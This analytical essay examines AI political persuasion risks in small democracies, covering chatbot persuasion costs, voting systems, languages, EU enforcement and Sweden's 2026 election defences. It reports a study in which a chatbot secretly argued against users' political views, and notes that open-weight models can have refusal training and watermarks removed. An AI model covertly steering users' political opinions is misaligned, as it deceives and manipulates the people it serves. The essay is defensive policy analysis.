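Getting 40% of a country's voters to talk to a political chatbot would be extremely difficult. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues ran a Facebook and Instagram advertisement that offered Americans $1 to have a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

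If all 1.5 million voters in a small country saw the same advertisement and responded at that rate, about 13,000 would have a conversation. On the assumptions above, that would produce about 220 lasting votes. A country with 150 million voters would produce about 22,000, the same small share. Winning 10,000 votes this way would take about 600,000 conversations, so a campaign would need to show the advertisement to about 68 million people, far more than the small country's 1.5 million voters.

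Money would be less of an obstacle. Advertising, payments and computing cost about $3.70 for each of the 73 conversations. At that price, shifting 1% of voters would cost about $3.3 million in the small country and $330 million in the large one, if enough people agreed to take part. This is about $220 a vote. Chen and colleagues estimated only $48 to $74, mainly because they assumed a conversation had a lasting effect of 5 points.

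Their conclusion that chatbots can persuade voters more cheaply than advertisements also depends on treating the two unequally. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to a real campaign. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that a chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, a vote won by video would cost about $7 instead of $100, far less than one won by chatbot. An attacker with a limited budget might therefore do better with ordinary video, whatever the size of the country.

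Models have improved since that study. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on two issues and found that they persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Greater persuasiveness makes each conversation more valuable, but it doesn't increase the number of people who want to have one.

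A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to recruit anyone, because it could secretly change what the chatbot says to its existing users. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested this with 3,160 Americans, who first used a chatbot normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

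The subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters, 40% of that group never encountered it. Support moved an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction, but the interval included zero (-1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The paper also cites an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

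If 30% of voters used a secretly biased chatbot and its effect were 1 point, it would shift 0.3% of the vote, or 4,500 votes in the small country and 450,000 in the large one. But the company's risks could differ. Participants noticed the bias and became less willing to recommend the chatbot. A company caught doing this would have less revenue to lose in a small country, and fewer outsiders may be able to check the chatbot's answers in the local language. There is no evidence that any company has chosen a small country for these reasons.

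Social media posts don't depend on people agreeing to a conversation, so these figures are of little use for judging the effect of a viral deepfake. They also leave out anything that persuades people not to vote. On current evidence, though, they do rule out a campaign that wins a small country's election mainly by inviting its voters to chat with an AI.

### Does the voting system matter more than the country's size?

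Some voting systems turn small changes in votes into large changes in power. Nobody seems to have compared the effect of AI persuasion across voting systems, so most of what follows is argument rather than evidence.

In a two-round presidential election, the first round may split the vote among many candidates, so a few votes can decide who reaches the runoff. In the first round of Romania's 2024 election, fewer than 3,000 votes separated second and third place. On the earlier assumptions, conversations with about 82,000 people, less than 0.5% of registered voters, could have reversed that order. However, an attacker would have had to know beforehand that those two places would be so close. The runoff also gives journalists time to investigate and voters a chance to unite against a surprise candidate. France and Brazil use two rounds as well, so any extra exposure isn't specific to small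 countries.

The evidence on referendums is better, though indirect. Chatbots moved Americans much more on a ballot measure, where few had settled opinions, than on the choice between presidential candidates, and the 21-point shift on basic income is consistent with this. But voters may be as firmly divided over joining the EU as over any presidential election. Moldova's EU referendum passed by about 10,500 votes, so roughly 5,250 people switching sides would have reversed it. That would have taken about 315,000 conversations, or one each with about a tenth of registered voters.

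Proportional systems with a threshold have a similar weakness. At the turnout in Latvia's October 2026 election, the 5% threshold was about 40,000 votes. A party 1,000 votes short could gain around five of the 100 seats by winning those votes, which would take about 60,000 conversations. Away from the threshold, 1,000 votes are worth about an eighth of a seat. Polls are rarely precise enough for an attacker to know which party will finish just short, and a party that gets in may still be left out of the governing coalition. Germany and Poland also have thresholds, so this weakness isn't specific to small democracies either.

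Some countries restrict campaigning or political coverage just before a vote. *Beyond Imagining*, from the cybersecurity company Check Point, argues that these silence periods let fake news go unchallenged, and that attackers often publish deepfakes shortly before election day for this reason. This is plausible because the rules bind broadcasters more tightly than anonymous accounts. In Surfshark's election tally, social media carried 84% of the deepfakes for which researchers could identify a channel. In Slovakia, however, police and fact-checkers responded to the fake recording within hours, despite the silence period. To find out whether such rules are harmful, researchers would need to compare how quickly corrections reach voters in countries with and without them.

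In hybrid regimes, the government itself may be the one using AI. Schroeder and colleagues think the most immediate risk in African countries with armed conflict may come from governments and their domestic challengers. They cite research that found fact-checkers in Ethiopia and Mali avoided sensitive political claims because of pressure. A false story that helps the government may then persist even if many people suspect it is false.

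This is one of the better-supported arguments about political systems, because governments have been documented using fake accounts and blocking platforms. These cases don't show that AI wins elections for governments, and Hungary's governing party lost despite its videos. *Addressing the risks of generative AI for democracy* describes AI disinformation as a significant risk in less democratic countries but also as prevalent in established democracies.

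### Could a small country be harder to persuade?

A country's small size may also protect its voters. A country with 1.5 million voters and a 100-seat parliament has one member for every 15,000 voters, while the US House of Representatives has one for more than 400,000. Voters in the small country are more likely to have met a candidate or to know somebody who has, so they may find it easier to recognise or check a false story. But close ties can also make a false story more convincing, since people may trust a fake that a cousin posts in a family chat group more than one from a stranger. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI fakes.

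A small country may also have few news outlets, which can make a fake easier to correct. If half the population watches the same evening bulletin, one report can reach most of the people who saw the fake or heard about it. Strong public media would help most, provided voters trust them. But that trust also makes them worth imitating, which is presumably why somebody made Ireland's fake withdrawal video look like a bulletin from the national broadcaster. Having few outlets also becomes a weakness if the government controls them.

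High trust may have protected Denmark before its March 2026 election, but Denmark is also rich and stable, and an attacker may have had more to gain elsewhere.

Foreign attackers usually lack local knowledge, but this protects voters only from foreigners who work without local help. In IPIE's data, foreign actors produced 20% of the incidents, and candidates and parties produced 25%. The source of another 46% is unknown, so foreign actors may have produced more than candidates and parties did. Foreign operations can also pay local people, as in Moldova.

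Attackers may prefer large countries because there is more to win. But a foreign government that wants to weaken an alliance might find a small member as useful as a large one if every member can veto decisions. Small members of the EU or NATO may therefore be more attractive targets than their populations suggest. This argument is only about motives, and counts of deepfakes are too unreliable to test it.

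People who run elections disagree about which countries should worry most. Participants at a workshop in South Africa raised the particular vulnerabilities of smaller countries, according to International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. But *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the head of the UK's Electoral Commission said a fake video like the one of a candidate in Ireland would "move a significant amount of votes" in a British election. The Irish candidate won easily, so the case that prompted the warning is poor evidence for it.

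Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI influenced the 2024 elections far less than predicted and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. If they are right, even a country twice as exposed as another would face only a small risk. IPIE (2025) is more worried about the use of AI in campaigns but agrees that its impact on any particular election is hard to measure.

### Is a small language more of a shield or a weak point?

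For most small European languages, it is now hard to argue that the language itself shields voters from AI persuasion. Leading models can already write many of these languages well, and local people made or spread much of the synthetic content in recent elections. A language more plausibly protects voters when models still write it badly, as with Kinyarwanda or Fijian, and the attacker has no local partner. Even then, it doesn't protect voters who also read a larger language.

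The weak-point hypothesis has better support, but mainly as a claim about defences. Many smaller languages have gaps in moderation, refusals or safety classifiers, which makes weak defences more likely. But each of these problems has exceptions, and Facebook was slow to remove a fake even in English-speaking Ireland.

Being small seems to harm a democracy separately from its language. Bolivia struggled to get platforms' attention even though its politics takes place mostly in Spanish, and a lone moderator can't cover a whole week however few posts there are. Changing an election also costs less in absolute terms in a smaller democracy. Together, these points make a reasonable case that smaller democracies are easier to attack and slower to get help. That case rests partly on a few countries' experiences, and nobody has systematically made the same comparison in large democracies.

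The weak-point hypothesis also applies to votes only if voters in small countries see more AI persuasion or are more easily persuaded by it. Neither the counts nor the experiments show either. A small country with poor moderation and a powerful local group willing to use AI is probably at greater risk than Denmark or the United States, but its language and size may matter less than the local group.

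## Which protections reach countries with small languages?

Protections carry over best to small languages when a country organises them itself or when they don't depend on a company reading the posts, as with closing accounts that behave alike. AI companies' safeguards and EU law reach small languages less reliably. Researchers have tested few of these protections in any small language, and nobody has measured whether they reduced how much voters were persuaded.

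### What AI companies offer

AI companies forbid deceptive campaigning in their usage policies, ban accounts that break the rules, put hidden marks in synthetic images and test models before release. The policies apply in every language, but a Latvian election official can't easily find out how well the models follow them in Latvian. Anthropic's election safeguards update doesn't break its rates down by language, and the company's 42-language score, which covers Yoruba and Igbo, measures general knowledge. The government institutes' joint tests in Kiswahili, Telugu and other languages left out political requests.

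Account bans probably depend less on language, because requests for many near-identical comments look suspicious in any language. OpenAI's threat reports have covered small countries such as Ghana and Rwanda, although the Ghanaian operation kept posting after the ban. Such reports list only what a company found, so if none mentions Icelandic, there may be no operation in Icelandic, or the company may have missed it.

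Hidden marks, such as Google's SynthID, help voters only if a platform reads the mark and displays a label. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that most AI content from parties in France's 2026 municipal elections carried no label, even when the file contained a mark. Labels were also missing in the Netherlands, where researchers flagged 192 posts with AI-generated visuals in ten days, most of them from political parties that could easily have added a label (University of Amsterdam, *New campaign tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label*, 2026). French and Dutch are well-resourced languages, so language size does not explain the missing labels.

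None of these measures binds someone running an open-weight model, who can leave out the hidden mark or remove the training that makes the model refuse. Company safeguards therefore offer little protection against a determined propagandist working in Icelandic, Czech or Albanian, because open-weight models already write those languages well. The safeguards probably matter more in a language such as Khmer, where a propagandist has more reason to use a commercial model.

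### What does EU law add?

The DSA's election duties give a small member state more leverage than it would have alone, because a platform that ignores Estonia may still act to avoid a fine from the European Commission. But these duties apply only to the largest platforms, so a network that everyone in Latvia used but nobody used elsewhere would be exempt.

The reporting rules cover only official EU languages, so they leave out languages spoken by large minorities, such as Russian in Latvia and Arabic in Sweden. They even leave out Luxembourgish, the national language of Luxembourg. A regulator therefore can't see whether a platform has cut its moderators for these languages before an election.

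The main test of the election duties is the case against TikTok over Romania. It covers whether TikTok's recommendation system was open to coordinated or automated manipulation and how the company handled political advertisements and paid political content, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024). When the case opened, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU had to act "swiftly and firmly", as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* records.

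The case was still open in February 2026. Separate proceedings against TikTok give an idea of how long such cases usually take. The dates come from Lacourt (2025), in *European Commission preliminarily findings*, Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary finding in its investigation into TikTok* and Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU’s probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026).

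| Subject | Case opened | Preliminary findings | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's public archive of advertisements | 19 February 2024 | 15 May 2025 | 15 months |
| Addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 | Almost 2 years |
| Election risks in Romania | 17 December 2024 | Still investigating on 4 February 2026 | More than 13 months |

Even the faster case took longer than any election campaign, because preliminary findings aren't a final decision. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) describes two speeds of enforcement under the DSA, a slow one for analysing risks and setting standards and a rushed, politically charged one for crises. Small countries need something in between. An official in Riga who finds a fake on the Thursday before a vote can't wait for a study of recommendation systems, and may not be able to start a political crisis over it either.

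An open case can still change a platform's behaviour. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), TikTok has taken steps to better detect and label political accounts and has announced a team of 120 experts for elections in Romania. The size of that team for one country suggests that pressure works, but TikTok acted after a court had annulled an election, and it isn't clear that a country without such a scandal would get the same response. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the slow reaction "a danger to democracy". A Dutch election observatory quoted by EUobserver made the same complaint and proposed that independent bodies certify platforms' moderation and that the EU monitor and enforce its rules in real time.

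### Advertising bans and labels

EU rules on political advertising have had a more visible effect. They require political ads to carry a clear label and name their sponsor, and Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply.

A complete ban on political ads suits countries with small languages because nobody has to decide whether an ad is true. The platform still has to recognise which ads are political, and that takes some local knowledge. For example, an ad that mentions only a local hospital may be about the main issue of the campaign. In Hungary, even a badly enforced ban removed most of the advantage that the governing side had bought. Elsewhere, a ban could favour whoever already has a large following, since a new party can no longer pay to introduce itself. The ban also doesn't protect people outside the EU, such as Moldovans.

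The EU's AI Act is supposed to make labels compulsory. Companies must mark their systems' output in a form that other software can read, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for obvious satire. In March 2026, the University of Amsterdam gave August 2026 as the starting date, although the Commission had already proposed giving companies more time to add the marks for existing AI generators. The Dutch and French counts predate August, so they show how parties behave when labelling is voluntary.

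A legal duty to label material will probably change how parties behave, because they can be identified and have reputations to protect. It is much less likely to affect an anonymous account that pretends to be a broadcaster, as in Ireland. Labels will therefore tend to appear on the less dangerous material. If voters come to expect labels, an unlabelled fake could look more genuine.

### What can a small market demand?

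Outside the EU, a government has to negotiate with platforms alone. Bolivia made no progress with them before its 2025 election, even though its politics is mostly in Spanish. Namibia has both a small market, with fewer than 2 million voters, and small languages. CIVICUS reports that crudely edited fakes aimed at women there exposed weak moderation in local languages.

Singapore, with fewer than 3 million voters, is the best example of success. During a campaign, its law forbids publishing AI-made or altered material that falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something, and it lets officials order platforms to take it down. CIVICUS judges that tight regulation protected Singapore's electoral process but put free expression at risk.

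Few small countries could copy this. Singapore is rich, and several platforms run their Asian business from there, which gives its officials leverage over the platforms' staff and profits. It also uses English and Mandarin, which models and moderators handle well. The officials who can order a removal answer to a government run by the same party since 1959.

A government's strongest threat is to block a platform, as Uganda did to Facebook in 2021. A democracy would find this threat hard to use, because a block during a campaign would also silence its own candidates. Small countries might do better to bargain as a group, roughly as EU members do through the DSA. But joining a group can limit what a country does by itself, as with the Irish Electoral Commission's unused powers over online disinformation.

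### How Sweden prepared for September 2026

Sweden has about 8 million voters and a Psychological Defence Agency whose job is to detect and counter foreign influence. Its preparations for the election of 13 September 2026 are unusually well documented. The agency didn't regard Sweden as a priority target for Russia, as it says in Psychological Defence Agency's *The 2026 Election*, but it thought the tense security situation could raise the risk. Government Offices of Sweden's *Protecting the 2026 elections* lists the main measures:

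- A permanent elections network brought together the Election Authority, police, Security Service, tax agency, telecoms regulator and others.
- A law in force since December 2025 made the Election Authority responsible for coordinating protection and required local authorities to report incidents to it promptly.
- Municipalities received training, and the parties in parliament received briefings and offers of help with cybersecurity.
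- The telecoms regulator and the Psychological Defence Agency kept in regular contact with the major platforms.
- The media agency ran an open course on judging information, with a module on AI planned and versions in English and Arabic.

The Arabic course matters because the DSA's language rules leave out Arabic, while a national agency can decide for itself which minorities need help. Fojo Media Institute's *New project to support newsrooms against disinformation ahead of Swedish election* (2026) describes support for journalists, with alerts about AI-generated content, independent fact-checks and help for smaller newsrooms, which are often the only ones covering a local candidate. But nothing on the government's list concerns how accurately chatbots answer voters' questions in Swedish.

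Sweden's clearest success came before the campaign. The Psychological Defence Agency's *Nätverket Holiday* (2026) describes a network of about 1,200 accounts on X, partly run by AI, that targeted Sweden and several other countries. The agency has evidence that a state ordered the network from a company in East Asia, but no definitive technical proof of who was behind it.

The network's Swedish accounts were more than ten years old, with new names and false location data placing them in Sweden. In spring 2025, some praised a political proposal while others attacked it, and they also posted about football and their summer holidays to seem human. The network went quiet late that year. When it returned, it was active around the clock, used sarcasm and humour, joined in attacks on politicians and got replies from real Swedes. Some of the accounts had earlier taken part in campaigns aimed at the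 United States, China and Taiwan, under other names and in other languages, so the supplier apparently had little trouble switching them to Swedish.

Sweden's central bank spotted the first accounts after an exercise that the agency had led. The agency then traced the larger network and worked with the telecoms regulator to alert X, which closed all the accounts in summer 2026. X had earlier listed no Swedish-speaking moderators, but Swedish institutions supplied the knowledge of the language, so X only had to confirm that the accounts broke its rules on coordinated fake behaviour. This approach is probably the most useful lesson for other small countries, because it needs neither a new law nor a change in how platforms hire. It does need an agency with enough staff to follow a network for months, which Latvia could probably manage more easily than Bolivia.

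The success came slowly, because the network had been active on and off for about a year. It may also have been quite small. The network made just over 50,000 posts, comments and shares, or about 42 per account, and the agency didn't measure whether they changed anyone's opinion.

### What happened after the Swedish vote?

The day after Sweden's election, the Psychological Defence Agency judged that no major cyberattack or coordinated foreign influence campaign had targeted the vote, according to Ålandstidningen's *Myndighet* (2026). Two days later, Euronews' *Sweden's election buffeted by suspicious social media accounts* (2026) reported that researchers had identified more than 8,500 suspicious accounts on X before the vote. Both can be true, because the accounts followed Swedish political voices, and thousands of fake followers can make somebody look popular without posting anything.

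The bigger problem came afterwards, when the centre-left opposition had a narrow preliminary lead and police were investigating suspected fraud in several places. Revontulet's *Valkollen* (2026) traces how one investigation, in the town of Borlänge, grew into a claim about the whole election. "Sweden has fallen" became a common slogan abroad. Sweden Herald's *Swedish election fraud claims spread abroad, driven by anti-immigration accounts* (2026) reports that the Swedish Institute, which monitors discussion of Sweden in 53 languages, had counted about 100,000 posts by early October. The institute's director said that accounts critical of immigration, with millions of followers, were driving the traffic.

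The slogan hardly appeared in Swedish. Revontulet found it or similar phrases in 63 of 91,424 posts, comments and articles from September. Swedes argued about fraud, but they used different words. A system that watched only Swedish posts for the slogan would have missed most of the relevant posts, and more Swedish-speaking moderators would not have helped with posts in other languages.

There is little sign that AI mattered much here. Large accounts with real followers don't need AI to spread a rumour, though Gustafsson (2026), in *Experten*, notes that it makes it harder to know who runs an account. The posts came too late to change any votes, but they could still damage trust. Hanna Linderstål, a security expert cited in the article, thinks the messages could amount to a long-term effort to manipulate how people see the political system, and she worries that people who think cheating is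 common will stop voting.

It is also hard to say how well the preparations worked. The agency that helped prepare the defence also judged the result, and did so within a day. A country that wasn't a priority target might have had a quiet campaign anyway. *Nine in ten Swedes believe AI generated fake images will influence election* (The Local, 2026) reports a survey in which 88% of Swedes expected somebody to use AI fakes to influence the result, and four in ten found it hard to tell whether a political post was AI-generated. The public was therefore well aware of the threat, but that doesn't mean people could resist manipulation. Repeated warnings might even have made some people more likely to believe that the election was crooked, though nobody has tested this.

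Norway checked more thoroughly. After its 2025 election, a ministry paid the country's defence research institute to look for foreign attempts to influence voters. *Økende, komplekst og uoversiktlig* (Sivertsen, Lundberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 22 million posts and comments from Facebook, X, TikTok and Telegram. These data are a much better basis for judgement than the absence of visible trouble on election night, but they can't show whether a protection worked unless researchers also compare places or periods with and without it.

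### Could these protections make things worse?

Rules on labelling and removal give power to whoever enforces them, which is dangerous in a hybrid regime. In Hungary, an authority controlled by the governing party could have ignored the party's own AI videos and ordered the opposition to take down a joke. Even an honest regulator would find such rules hard to apply. Badgi (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up*, describes governments struggling to distinguish political expression from deception and to enforce their rules before voters see the material.

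One reply is to regulate behaviour instead of content. Sweden's agency stresses that coordinated fake behaviour is manipulation whether or not the claims are true, so officials don't need to rule on what anyone may say. Requiring disclosure is also safer than removing content, because a wrongly labelled video stays online. Enforcement can be independent of the national government, as it partly is in the EU, where the Commission supervises the largest platforms.

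These replies seem convincing for Sweden, and fairly convincing for Hungary while it is in the EU. They are weak for Ethiopia, where no outside body could stop the government from calling its critics a fake network. In such a country, helping independent fact-checkers is probably better protection than passing a new law.

Another objection is that when governments and researchers collect more text and speech in a small language to improve protection, propagandists can use the resulting models too. The objection is weak for languages such as Icelandic or Maltese, because leading models already write them well. More data in these languages would add little to what an attacker can do, but it could still help moderators, classifiers and fact-checkers a lot.

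The argument for keeping a language out of AI is stronger for Kinyarwanda or Fijian, where clumsy models may still slow an attacker down. But doing so would also deprive speakers of translation, education and medical advice, a large loss for an uncertain protection. Developers could reduce the risk by teaching a safety classifier to recognise harmful requests in a language, and testing refusals with native speakers, before they release a model that writes the language well. Teaching the classifier may take only a few dozen examples, which would do almost nothing to make a model more fluent.
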